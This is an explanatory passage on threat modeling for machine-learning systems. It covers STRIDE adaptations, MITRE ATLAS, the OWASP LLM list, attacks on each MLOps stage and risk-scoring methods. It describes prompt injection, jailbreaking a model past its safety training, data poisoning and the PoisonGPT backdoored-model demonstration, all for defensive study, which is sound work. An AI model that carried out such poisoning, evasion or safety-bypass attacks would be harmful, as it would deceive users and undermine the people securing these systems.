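Mauri and Damiani start from the assets that a machine-learning project creates, such as raw data, labels, test cases and predictions. As in FMEA, they describe how each asset can fail. They then identify the security property that each failure violates and the corresponding STRIDE category. Altered labels, for example, violate integrity, which corresponds to tampering.

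They tried this on a system that predicts equipment failures for a renewable-energy company. Devices at the power stations sign their measurements, so an attacker cannot easily insert false ones. But the company adds the labels later, on its own platform, so the signatures don't stop someone from changing a label from "normal" to "faulty". An analyst who noted only that the data are signed would miss this. The image-sharing site has the same problem when it checks who sent a report and then assumes the resulting label is true.

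The lookup table is less reliable than the example. For labelled data, it lists only spoofing and tampering, so an analyst who followed it mechanically would not consider denial of service. Yet in the same row, Mauri and Damiani describe an attack on availability, in which someone adds so many random examples that no model trained on the data is useful.

Jaal and Bahsi object that the link between this method and the diagram is unclear, and that security professionals who do not know FMEA will find it complex. Their contribution is to draw the model's whole life cycle, from data preparation to performance monitoring, in standard notation. They found 18 threats to the machine-learning parts of the healthcare system. Ten were conventional, such as eavesdropping on patient data, and eight were attacks on learning or prediction. It is useful to look for both kinds together because one often makes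 the other easier. For example, an attacker who intercepts a patient's queries and the model's answers could use them to build a copy of the model and practise attacks on it.

Four experts from the researchers' professional networks agreed that the threats were relevant. Their agreement does not show that the list is complete, and they named some possible gaps, including insiders and backdoors.

### Where the six categories stretch

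*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026), which is unrelated to Mauri and Damiani's framework despite the name, keeps the letters of STRIDE but gives them new meanings. Spoofing means impersonating a trusted model, tampering means poisoning, and repudiation means losing track of where an output came from. Information disclosure means recovering training data through queries, denial of service means making the model use up computing power, and elevation of privilege means getting a model to ignore its safety training.

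They tested the framework on one chatbot in a sandbox, using 50 hostile prompts, each run three times. Adding two defences cut the attacks' success rate from 80 percent to 15 percent. This shows that the defences worked against those kinds of prompts, but not that the new meanings helped to find the weakness, because prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, was already well known.

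None of the new meanings given to the six STRIDE categories covers evasion, an attack in which an altered picture passes as harmless. Other analysts do include evasion in STRIDE, but under different categories from one another.

| Attack | Where analysts put it | Why it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Elevation of privilege, or denial of service if any wrong answer will do (Marshall and colleagues); tampering (Jaal and Bahsi) | The uploader has every right to upload, and nobody alters the picture afterwards |
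| Poisoning through the report button | Tampering, as with all poisoning (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz) | Users have permission to send reports |
| Copying a model by querying it | Tampering or information disclosure, followed by a question mark (Marshall and colleagues) | Each query is legitimate, and the attacker never opens the model file |
| Finding out whether a picture was in the training data | A privacy issue and not a security issue (Marshall and colleagues) | The attacker infers the fact without reading the data |

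Jaal and Bahsi's choice makes sense for their case, in which an attacker changes a patient's data on the way to the model. On the image-sharing site, the attacker prepares the picture before uploading it. Elevation of privilege describes this attack better, because the model decides what the public may see and the attacker gets around that decision. That category would be odd for a sticker that hides a stop sign from a car, since the car was not deciding whether to grant anybody a privilege.

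Putting a threat in the wrong category can do harm when the category suggests the wrong defence. For example, a team that files evasion under tampering could mark it as solved because the connection is encrypted. Encryption is a standard defence against tampering, but an encrypted connection still delivers the attacker's picture to the site unchanged. When the category doesn't mislead the team in this way, the choice may not matter. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) notes that one threat can belong to several categories, and a team that has found a threat can deal with it under any of them.

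A better test of STRIDE is whether a team using its six categories would find these attacks. Shostack wrote in 2020 that he would not generally expect analysts to find evasion this way without special training. Jaal and Bahsi did find it, but they worked with published lists of attacks, including Microsoft's. Nagaraja and Bahsi also took most of their threats from such lists, mainly MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Neither study compared its results with those of analysts who had only STRIDE. The claim that STRIDE suffices is therefore unproven, and the example of the 200 reporters is evidence against it. A team can use the diagram and the six categories to decide where to look, but to find attacks on learning it also needs to know what such attacks are like.

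Shostack himself seems to have moved towards this view. In 2020 he was considering treating the new attacks as subsets of STRIDE, but he left open whether that was best. *PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) keeps STRIDE for the whole system and adds eight prompts for any part that uses a language model: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphisation, answers nobody can explain, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering, and bias. Several of these, such as hallucination and over-reliance, can cause harm without an attacker, so a hazard analysis should find them as well.

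The second edition of his textbook has the same division, with one chapter on STRIDE and another on threats to language models, according to Shostack + Associates' *Supplemental materials for Threat Modeling*. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling* announcement gives a publication date of 2 February 2027 and mentions a new chapter on boundaries, which Shostack added after watching students struggle with them.

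PHANTOM-B is for teams that use a language model, and Shostack deliberately left out threats to those who train one. It would apply to the image-sharing site's use of a language model to check the text inside pictures. But the false reports do their harm in the training of the site's own image classifier. For training, the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* suggests extending STRIDE with the help of BIML's 2024 risk analysis of language models. The site's classifier is not a language model, so its team would have to work out which of those risks apply.

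## Known attacks on each stage of the MLOps pipeline

A checklist such as STRIDE prompts the image-sharing site's team to consider whether someone could corrupt its training labels. The team can look up in a catalogue of known attacks whether anyone has done this to a similar product, how they got in and what damage they did. The catalogue also helps the team think of attacks on learning, which STRIDE's six categories describe poorly, and explain to a sceptical manager why one of them deserves a week of work. Thoughtworks reports in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that, in its consulting experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as boxes to tick.

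### ATLAS and the OWASP lists

MITRE, a US nonprofit, maintains ATLAS, which it describes as a knowledge base drawn from real attacks and from realistic demonstrations by security teams (MITRE, 2023). ATLAS follows the format of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. In this format, a tactic is an attacker's goal at one point in the attack, such as getting into the network, and a technique is a way of achieving it, such as a phishing email. Case studies describe whole attacks as sequences of techniques. On the image-sharing site, for example, an attacker might phish a moderator, log in as that moderator and change training labels. Only the last step involves machine learning, and the team may find it easier to stop one of the first two.

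ATLAS had 30 techniques and 13 case studies when MITRE (2021) launched it, and 14 of its 16 tactics came from ATT&CK. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* lists 84 techniques and 42 case studies in version 5.1.0, from November 2025. By August 2026, Expel's *What is MITRE ATLAS?* counted 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques under 16 tactics. Version 5.4.0 came out in February 2026, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, so a team should record which release it used. Some of the growth comes from MITRE's effort to cover language models and agents (programs in which a language model takes actions by itself), so it does not mean that attacks have tripled.

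Since September 2025, each technique has also had a maturity level, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines by the evidence for the technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if a security team has made it work on a realistic system, and "realized" if attackers have used it in an actual incident. A team with little time can start with the "realized" techniques.

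A team that used ATLAS without ATT&CK would miss many of the ordinary ways into its systems. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK has 227 techniques for company networks alone, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), and now includes some that involve AI. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) examined 333 ATT&CK techniques and found that ATLAS had explicit cross-references for only 33.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit, publishes short ranked lists to help developers decide what to deal with first. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 order for products built on language models:

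1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (giving the model more tools or permissions than it needs)
4. Supply chain risks
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses
10. Improper output handling

A companion list covers agents. OWASP has also published a draft list for machine-learned models in general, which would suit the image-sharing site's classifier better. The US standards agency NIST defines the attacks exactly in a taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The latest draft, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026), sorts attacks by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

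### A survey of MLOps through ATLAS

Patel and colleagues used ATLAS to find out which attacks on MLOps had happened and which were still theoretical. They divided the life cycle into design and setup, model development and evaluation, and operations. They assigned ATLAS techniques to each part and looked for an incident or a red-team exercise (an attack by specialists with the owner's permission) as evidence for each technique.

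Their summary table lists 29 techniques and gives an example for 26. The three without examples are flooding a system with misleading data, extracting private data through a model's predictions, and recovering a language model's hidden instructions. They class eight techniques as attacks that ordinary computer systems also face, and six of those fall under design and setup.

The figure of 26 out of 29 overstates the evidence. Five examples appear twice, leaving 21 separate cases, and researchers or red teams carried out at least nine of those. The table lists these in the same column as real crimes, which hides the difference that ATLAS's maturity levels were meant to record. The count of eight for the overlap with ordinary security is also probably too low. Patel and colleagues class denial of service against a model as unique to machine learning, but their example is a mathematics chatbot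 with no limit on requests, a familiar weakness of web services.

### From training data to monitoring

Each stage of the pipeline gives an attacker something different to steal or corrupt.

| Stage | Asset | Main attack | Possible result on the image-sharing site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources and labels | Training pictures and their labels | Poisoning | The next model passes any violent picture that carries a certain logo |
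| Third-party models and packages | The computers that load them, and the models built on them | Malicious packages and model files | A downloaded model gives a stranger control of the training server |
| Training jobs | Computing power, and the data and passwords that the jobs use | Intrusion through an unprotected service | Strangers mine cryptocurrency and copy private pictures |
| Model registry | Finished models | Theft or replacement with stolen credentials | A thief practises on a private copy of the filter |
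| Inference service | Correct predictions, and what the model has learned | Evasion, copying the model, extraction of training data | Altered violent pictures get past the filter |
| Monitoring | Logs and alarms | False or missing data | Staff overlook a real alarm among thousands of false ones |

**Data sources and labels.** In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. A coordinated group of users taught it to post abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Like the 200 people who misused the report button, these users did not need to break into any system.

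Poisoning can be harder to notice than it was in Tay's case. Patel and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoning 0.01 percent of a data set was enough to cause errors the attacker chose, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. That would be 1,000 pictures in a collection of ten million. A team that checked only average accuracy before release would probably approve the poisoned model.

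**Third-party models and packages.** In late December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store of Python software, under the name of a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. For several days, routine installations of PyTorch's test version automatically downloaded the malicious package, which sent system information and secret login keys to the attacker.

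Model files can be dangerous because some formats allow code that runs as soon as somebody loads the model. Hawkins and Thompson, in *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, mention an attack in which more than 100 models on Hugging Face, a public model store, contained code that let an outsider control the computer that loaded them. A model can also be harmful without containing malicious code, and scanning the file for such code would then not reveal the problem. In the PoisonGPT demonstration of 2023, researchers altered a language model so that it gave false answers on chosen topics but still passed standard benchmarks.

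**Training jobs.** The program Ray spreads training and other heavy computation across many machines. Its makers designed it to run inside a trusted network, so its service for submitting jobs did not require a password. Some companies connected it to the internet anyway. In the ShadowRay campaign, which began in September 2023, intruders used these open services to run their own programs, mine cryptocurrency and copy training data. Patel and colleagues report that the intruders compromised more than 5,000 servers. A data-flow diagram with a trust boundary around the training machines could have exposed the mistake if somebody had compared it with the real network.

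**Model registry.** Many companies keep their data, training jobs and models on one commercial platform, so a single password may give access to several stages of the pipeline. In early 2025, Hawkins and Thompson, of IBM's X-Force Red team, published a demonstration of what an attacker could do with stolen credentials on three such platforms. On Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, they took the models available to a data scientist who had been tricked into granting access. On BigML, they used an access key left in public program code to take private data sets. On Google's Vertex AI, they used credentials from an engineer's computer to export models. They also covered poisoning the training data.

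These attacks were demonstrations, so they don't show how often criminals do the same. But they mostly relied on functions that the platforms offer to legitimate users, which software updates will not remove. The amount an intruder can take depends largely on each employee's access permissions.

**Inference service.** In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight got malicious programs past Cylance's antivirus model by adding harmless text that didn't stop the programs from working. This is evasion, the same attack that a user of the image-sharing site would attempt with an altered picture. Other researchers have cloned commercial translation systems by sending them well-chosen queries and training a new model on the answers. Patel and colleagues give no example of anyone extracting training data through a model's predictions, although researchers recovered hundreds of passages word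 for word from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2020.

Attackers may be after a company's credentials and computing power rather than its model. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, August 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI services that Microsoft's security researchers investigated. The intruders exploited LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests from a company's applications to models from different providers. They collected credentials, set up ways to keep their access and mined cryptocurrency. A gateway of this kind usually holds the access keys for every provider the company uses, so one break-in can expose all those accounts.

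**Monitoring.** An attacker could flood a detector with inputs that trigger false alarms until staff stop paying attention, or could alter the logs. This is one of the techniques for which Patel and colleagues found no example. There is, however, evidence that attackers go unnoticed. ShadowRay had been running for about six months when security researchers made it public in March 2024. Hawkins and Thompson point to a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of MLOps platforms. Such rules are hard to write because an intruder who exports a model with a data scientist's password looks the same as a data scientist doing their job. Each company has to work out for itself which exports would be unusual.

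### Whether ordinary security failures matter more

A security manager could object that most of this damage had little to do with machine learning. The PyTorch impostor exploited a name clash, and ShadowRay exploited a service without a password. Cryptocurrency miners want fast processors, whatever model runs on them. On this view, the image-sharing site should protect its passwords and close its open services before addressing poisoned labels.

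OWASP's figures give the objection some support. For the 2026 list, it collected 7,714 incidents and could classify 6,639 of them, according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*. It gave experts' votes about 75 percent of the weight and incidents about 25 percent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that the experts put prompt injection first, but that it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP argues that teams work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if experts overrated the threat, and OWASP's data cannot show which explanation is right. Incident counts also don't measure damage, and some of the incidents were probably accidents, since misinformation, which ranks high by number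 of incidents, often needs no attacker.

Incident records also over-represent attacks that are easy to notice. A company can detect a cryptocurrency miner on its servers from the electricity bill and the unfamiliar program. An altered picture that gets past the image-sharing site's filter looks like any other picture on the site, and a poisoned model looks much like a badly trained one. The true number of attacks on models is therefore probably higher than the recorded number, though nobody can say by how much.

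MITRE cites an ATLAS case study in which an attack on a foreign tax authority's face-recognition system led to losses of more than $77 million. Patel and colleagues include the case of ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US government agencies. Fraudsters passed its checks to claim benefits. In both cases the model controlled access to money, so the fraudsters set out to fool it. Their methods were fairly crude. The tax fraudsters animated photographs and substituted the result for the live camera picture, and one man who claimed unemployment benefits through ID.me sent photographs of himself in a wig. The manager is right that attackers seldom need sophisticated mathematics, but that doesn't mean the model can be left undefended.

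The two kinds of attack also overlap. Hawkins and Thompson needed only a stolen password to reach the training data, and the same access controls would hinder a thief, a miner and a poisoner. It makes sense for the image-sharing site to start with those controls because they protect nearly every stage. However, they will not stop somebody from uploading an altered violent picture from an ordinary account, which many of the site's attackers want to do. The team should therefore test the filter against such pictures even if its incident log contains none.

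## Ranking hazards and threats

A team that searches thoroughly for hazards and threats will find more than it can deal with. Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, notes that a single FMEA can have hundreds of lines, and the analysis of the trail assistant produced 1,159 hazards before anyone merged them. The consequences range from death to mild annoyance, so the team has to decide what to work on first.

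The usual basis for this decision is

risk = likelihood × severity.

Multiplying a hazard's likelihood by its severity works if the team can measure both. Suppose a delivery robot hits someone on one trip in 50,000, at an average cost of $10,000, and loses the groceries on one trip in 100, at a cost of $30. Collisions then cost an average of 20 cents a trip and lost groceries 30 cents. This ranks lost groceries above injuries, which many people would take as a reason not to price injuries this way. Most teams don't have such figures and use scores instead.

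### The risk priority number

In FMEA, the traditional score is the risk priority number:

RPN = *S* × *O* × *D*.

*S* is the severity of the effect, *O* is how often the cause occurs, and *D* is how hard the failure is to detect in time. The team scores each from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst, multiplies the three scores, and starts with the failure that has the highest product. The table gives invented scores for two failures of the train door. Its last column shows the rating from a newer method, action priority.

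| Failure | *S* | *O* | *D* | RPN | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The door traps a passenger, who dies when the train leaves | 10 | 2 | 5 | 100 | Medium |
| A reflection keeps the door open and delays the train | 4 | 5 | 6 | 120 | Low |

Ranking by risk priority number (RPN) puts the delay above the death. Carmakers knew about this problem. Their older manual required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020). That rule keeps a team from ignoring the death, but the delay still has the higher RPN.

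*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) explains that the scores shouldn't be multiplied because they are ordinal: they only put categories in order. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, and products are meaningful only for quantities with such ratios. The railway could have numbered its ten severity categories from 1 to 9 and then 15 without changing their order. The death would then have scored 150 and ranked first, with no change to the door.

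Wheeler also notes that the 1,000 combinations of scores produce only 120 different products, some of which come from as many as 24 combinations. A hazardous failure that occurs without warning and a flaw in fit and finish, each affecting about one car in three, can both score 360. The hazardous failure scores no higher because engineers have a fair chance of catching it before production.

### Priority tables

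In 2019, the German and North American car industry associations published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the RPN with action priority, as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains. SAE International (2021) added the method to its own FMEA standard. The team still scores *S*, *O* and *D*, but looks up the combination in a table instead of multiplying the scores. The table weights severity most, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must either act or record a strong justification for not acting. If it is medium, the team should do one or the other, and if it is low, the team doesn't have to do either.

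Barsalou compared the two methods on 10,000 simulated combinations of scores. Of the 3,199 with high priority, 249 had an RPN below 100, so a company that acted only on RPNs of 100 or more would have skipped them. It would also have acted on 625 combinations with low priority. Each score from 1 to 10 was equally common in the simulation, which is unlikely in a real FMEA, so the proportions there may differ.

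The table correctly ranks the lethal door failure above the one that causes a delay, but only narrowly. If the railway improved its checks enough to lower the lethal failure's detection score from 5 to 4, its priority would drop to low, the same as the delay's. An occurrence score of 1 always gives a low priority, even for a lethal failure. This may be reasonable for a steel bolt with decades of records, but few teams could justify an occurrence score of 1 for a learned model.

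### Likelihoods that change in use

A model's overall error rate depends on how often it meets each kind of situation. If *g* stands for a kind of situation,

P(error) = Σ P(*g*) × P(error | *g*),

where the sum covers all kinds. Suppose the delivery robot's detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 at dusk. If 1 percent of the test pictures show dusk, the measured miss rate is about 1 in 5,000. If the robots then make 20 percent of their trips at dusk, the rate in use is about 1 in 480, ten times higher, with exactly the same model. A likelihood score based on the test would be wrong from the first day, and drift can make it worse.

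The same sum hides harm to small groups. For example, suppose two hazards cause equally severe injuries. The first gives every pedestrian a 1 in 100,000 chance of injury. The second affects only wheelchair users, who make up 0.5 percent of pedestrians, and injures 1 in 1,000 of them. Averaged over all pedestrians, the second hazard injures 1 in 200,000, so it ranks lower, yet it exposes each wheelchair user to 100 times the risk from the first. Ranking by total harm is defensible when the same people bear all the risks, but here only wheelchair users bear the second risk. The team can avoid the problem by giving such a group its own line and scoring the likelihood for a member of that group.

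### Likelihood when someone is trying

Security teams often rank threats in a similar way. *Security and Privacy* describes how developers or security experts estimate likelihood and damage on rough scales and multiply the scores. Kästner says that the exact values do not matter as long as the team judges risks relative to each other. But the values can change the ranking unless one threat is at least as bad as the other on both scales. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, an attack with low likelihood and high damage scores 3, and one with medium likelihood and medium damage scores 4. If they count as 1, 3 and 10, the first attack scores 10 and the second scores 9, so the order reverses.

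An attack's likelihood also depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Someone who attacks for money will probably try only if

*p* × *G* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain and *c* the cost. Suppose a firm charges $50 to get a competitor's picture removed from the image-sharing site. It needs reports from five accounts, which it buys for $2 each and cannot reuse. Spending $10 to earn $50 is good business, so the site should expect many such attacks. If the site then requires a verified phone number and the price of an account rises to $15, the attack costs $75 and is no longer worthwhile. Kästner makes the general point that no defence against poisoning is complete, but each one raises the attacker's costs.

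The likelihood of this attack has fallen from high to low, although the model is no better. The phone check hardly affects the 200 people who dislike animal-welfare campaigners, however, because they already have accounts and are not doing it for money. The firm may also switch to another method, such as false copyright complaints, which makes that threat more likely. Accidents do not adapt in this way. Heating the train's camera lens, for example, does not make frost more likely elsewhere on the train. A team therefore needs to score its threats again after choosing its defences, because the first scores were for a product without them.

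### Severity first, or no probabilities at all

Wheeler's alternative to the RPN is to score severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 5 and write the three digits side by side instead of multiplying them. A lethal failure might get 513 and a nuisance 233. Sorting these codes ranks failures by severity and uses the other two scores only to break ties. One objection is that a lethal failure that almost never happens (511) still ranks above a crippling one that happens constantly and escapes every check (455). A reader of Wheeler's column raised this objection about the codes 811 and 799.

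VDA describes a still coarser method for reviewing design changes, called design review based on failure mode. The team rates the possible effects of each failure as high, medium or low, and generally does not rate occurrence. VDA warns that the ratings depend on the team's experience and may be too high or too low.

STPA estimates no probabilities, so an analyst using it cannot dismiss a fatal scenario by guessing that it is rare. But whoever holds the budget still has to choose between two fatal scenarios, and if that person privately considers one far-fetched, nobody can check that judgment. It seems better to sort findings by severity first, then record a rough likelihood for each finding within a group, with the evidence for it, even if the evidence is only one engineer's opinion.

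### Scoring attacks on production systems

Two methods for machine learning aim for more precise rankings. In *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) start with 15 assets of a typical pipeline, from the raw data store to the monitoring of the finished model. They describe attacks on these assets by the access and knowledge an attacker needs, the impact, and how well the attack performs. Eight experts compared such attributes in pairs, judging, for example, whether it is harder to get similar data or to manipulate a sensor. Their answers set each attribute's weight in a severity score. The experts' agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts as strong.

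Evasion and model copying ranked among the most severe attacks because an outsider can carry them out with little more than the ability to send queries. Poisoning scored fairly low because the attacker must be able to write to the training data.

To assess a particular system, Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, a program that draws attack graphs. An attack graph shows every known chain of steps by which an attacker could reach a goal. The risk at any point *a* in the graph is

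Risk(*a*) = *I*(*a*) × *LH*(*a*),

where *I* is the impact and *LH* the likelihood that an attacker gets there. If an attack needs several steps, the program multiplies their likelihoods. If either of two routes is enough, it computes *LH*₁ + *LH*₂ − *LH*₁*LH*₂. An ordinary software weakness gets 0.71, 0.61 or 0.35, depending on how hard it is to exploit, and attacks on the model get the same three values according to their performance. The formula as printed gives the highest value to the attacks that perform worst, but the worked example uses the values the other way round, which makes more sense.

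The example is a small invented company network with two routes to fooling the model.

| Route | Steps and their likelihoods | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Find an altered input that fools the model (0.61) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Poisoning | Take over the web server (0.71), change the stored training data (0.61), corrupt the next model (0.35) | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The company should therefore deal with evasion first, although poisoning has twice the impact. The graph improves on scoring each weakness separately because it shows that the poisoner needs two break-ins. However, the ranking depends heavily on drawing the system correctly. On the image-sharing site, users can influence the training labels through the report button, so a poisoner needs no break-in. Without the first two steps, the risk of poisoning is 0.35 × 0.66 = 0.23, and poisoning ranks first.

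The numbers have other weaknesses. Multiplying the steps treats them as independent, but an intruder skilled enough to take over the web server will probably manage the database too. Impact in the example depends on which security properties the attack violates, so fooling a photo filter would count the same as fooling a pedestrian detector. The formula also has no term for incentives, so a casual intruder and a government's hackers get the same likelihood if they use the same route. Bitton and colleagues demonstrated the method on this one network and did not compare its rankings with real attacks. The experts agreed with one another, but they could all be mistaken.

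### CORTEX

Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, cover accidents as well as attacks. They sorted reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, into 29 groups such as prompt injection, discriminatory outcomes and drift. Each group gets a likelihood *L* from 0 to 5, based on how often it appears in the database, and an impact *I* from 1 to 5. With the settings they used, these combine into

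*U* = 1 − e^(−3*LI*/25).

The final score is a weighted sum:

Score = 0.35*U* + 0.15*C* + 0.15*G* + 0.10*T* + 0.10*E* + 0.15*R*.

The other letters stand for values between 0 and 1 that describe the sensitivity of the context (*C*), the level of governance (*G*), technical exposure (*T*), exposure to the public and to other countries (*E*), and the risk left after safeguards (*R*). A score of 0.85 or more is "critical", and one below 0.30 is "minimal".

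Muhammad and colleagues scored all 29 groups for a general-purpose chat assistant. They used the same *C*, *G*, *T*, *E* and *R* for every group, and these add 0.4375 to each score. The ranking therefore depends only on *L* × *I*, which has the same fault as the RPN because it multiplies two ordinal scores. Two groups with a likelihood of zero still score 0.438, and the highest possible score for this assistant is 0.770, so no finding about it can be rated minimal or critical.

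Two parts of the formula work against their stated purpose. Muhammad and colleagues want *U* to amplify the most serious combinations, but *U* rises more slowly as *L* × *I* increases. Raising *L* × *I* from 0 to 5 adds 0.451 to *U*, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds 0.041. *G* goes up when the law requires more oversight, which is reasonable for a dangerous use, but it also goes up when a company has outside auditors check its policies, so better governance makes the product look riskier.

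For ten of the groups, the researchers ran a simulation that varied the inputs slightly at random. The scores barely changed, with standard deviations of 0.011 to 0.015. This shows that the scores are stable under small changes in the inputs, but not that high-scoring problems do more harm. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that incidents go unreported and that the impact scores rely heavily on expert judgement. They say they classified more than 1,200 incidents, but the counts in their table add up to 624.

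Counting reports is especially misleading for failures that keep people from noticing problems. "Lack of monitoring" gets a likelihood of only 1 out of 5, perhaps because a company that doesn't monitor its model has little to report. The assistant's developers would do better to use the 29 groups as a checklist and estimate how often each problem occurs from their own logs and tests.

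## Accidents and attacks analysed together, tested on a language-model agent

CORTEX ranks accidents and attacks on one list, but most of the methods described so far cover only one or the other. Whether engineers should look for both together depends partly on how much they care why something went wrong.

In April 2026, a false radio alarm stopped four high-speed trains in Taiwan. Prosecutors later indicted a university student, whom they accuse of getting into the railway's radio system and sending the alarm, according to Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026). A Chinese-language report, SETN's *男大生駭無線電害高鐵急停*, adds that an investigation found the student had triggered the alarm by mistake. The student's intent will matter in court, but the railway had to do the same work either way because its network had accepted an alarm from an outsider.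 It changed the identity settings of its radios, added encrypted authentication and began checking for radios that register from unexpected places.

### The case for one analysis

A hazardous state is equally dangerous whether an accident or an attack caused it. An attacker who sends the train's door controller an old picture of an empty doorway causes the same error as a frozen camera image or a model that misses a passenger. In all three cases, the pressure sensor can still reopen the door. A time stamp on each picture would expose both the frozen image and the old one, as long as the attacker cannot forge the stamp. Separate safety and security teams might each pay for a safeguard without noticing that a single one would address both problems.

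*Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) lists four ways safety and security requirements can be related. They can reinforce each other, as with the time stamp. One can depend on the other, since the door is not safe if anybody can replace its software. They can also conflict, or have no effect on each other. A team that looks at only one kind of requirement is likely to miss the dependencies and conflicts.

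*Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems* (Charnetzki and Pomales, MITRE, 2025) covers malicious use and honest error in one model of systems that look up documents before a language model answers. It uses STPA to derive six scenarios, from a malicious user producing harmful content to an ordinary user relying on the system too much. In its example, a tool for business analysts, only poor answers that nobody notices rated high for both technical risk and impact. Malicious use, which a team of security specialists working alone might well have examined first, rated high for technical risk but moderate for impact.

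However, the model includes only attackers who are users, and none of its questions cover who could have written the documents that the system looks up.

### What changes when somebody is trying

Engineers normally promise that a system will work if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. In security, however, "the Environment actively seeks to invalidate the System's assumptions", according to *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025). For example, a railway can safely assume that frost will not cover its cameras in July, but a vandal can paint over them at any time.

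An attack-fault tree is a fault tree in which some of the basic events are steps that an attacker takes. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (2024) warns against combining both kinds of event in a single measure, because components fail with some probability, whereas attackers choose their steps, each at a cost. The paper therefore studies the trade-off between an attacker's costs and the probability of a system failure. The table applies this idea to the train door, using invented costs and the failure rates given earlier. It assumes that the model reports an empty doorway when paint covers the lens, and that the controller interprets a lack of signal from the sensor as meaning that nobody is touching the door.

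| What the attacker does | Cost | Chance of trapping a passenger who is in the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 1.1 in a million |
| Paints over the camera | $10 | 101 in a million |
| Paints over the camera and cuts the sensor's cable | $210 | Nearly certain |

If the model and the sensor fail independently, they fail together 1 time in 10 million. The attacker can make them fail together every time for $210, so their failures can be treated as independent only when nobody is causing them deliberately.

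*Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) uses copulas, functions that combine separate probabilities into a joint one, to model the dependence between faults and cyber threats in connected cars. This is better than multiplying the two probabilities, which would treat faults and threats as independent. But someone has to supply the strength of the dependence, and an attacker can change it.

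Safety and security specialists also differ in training and vocabulary. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper about the Chinese word that covers both safety and security, describes a framework by Johnson and Kelly in which safety and security work stay fairly independent but exchange information at set points. This seems the most practical arrangement. The teams can share one list of losses and hazards, search separately for accidental and deliberate causes, and then review the safeguards together, because one team's safeguard can create a problem for the other.

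### A sticker that stops the line

Suppose the driverless train brakes whenever its front camera's model reports an obstacle. A safety engineer will like this rule because a false alarm delays the train by only a few minutes, but it also lets a vandal halt the line by finding a sticker that the model mistakes for a person and putting it on a platform. Attackers have already done something similar by radio. In August 2023, false emergency signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains in Poland (Radio Poland, *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland*, 2023). A simple walkie-talkie seems to have been enough to send the signals.

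The railway could add a radar, which a sticker would not fool, but would then have to decide what the train does when the camera and the radar disagree. Suppose each misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and raises a false alarm on 1 clear stretch of track in 1,000, independently of the other.

| Rule | Missed obstacles | False stops | To halt the train, an attacker must fool | To hide an obstacle, an attacker must fool |
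|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake if either reports an obstacle | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500 | One of them | Both |
| Brake only if both report an obstacle | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Both | One of them |

Neither rule is better against every attacker. A collision is worse than a delay, so the railway should probably brake if either reports an obstacle and find another way to deal with the false stops. Taiwan's railway could authenticate its radios, but no railway can authenticate the light a camera receives from a sticker.

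A remote operator could look at the picture and let the train continue at walking pace. But this permission is a new control action and needs its own analysis. An attacker impersonating the operator could send the train towards a real obstacle, and an operator tired after thirty false alarms might let the train continue towards a real person.

A quick way to restart the trains would be useful even without an attack on the line. In June 2026, every train in Germany stopped for about two hours after workers replaced a part of the railway's communication system, according to ABC News' *German railway says outage that halted all trains* (2026).

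### STPA-Sec

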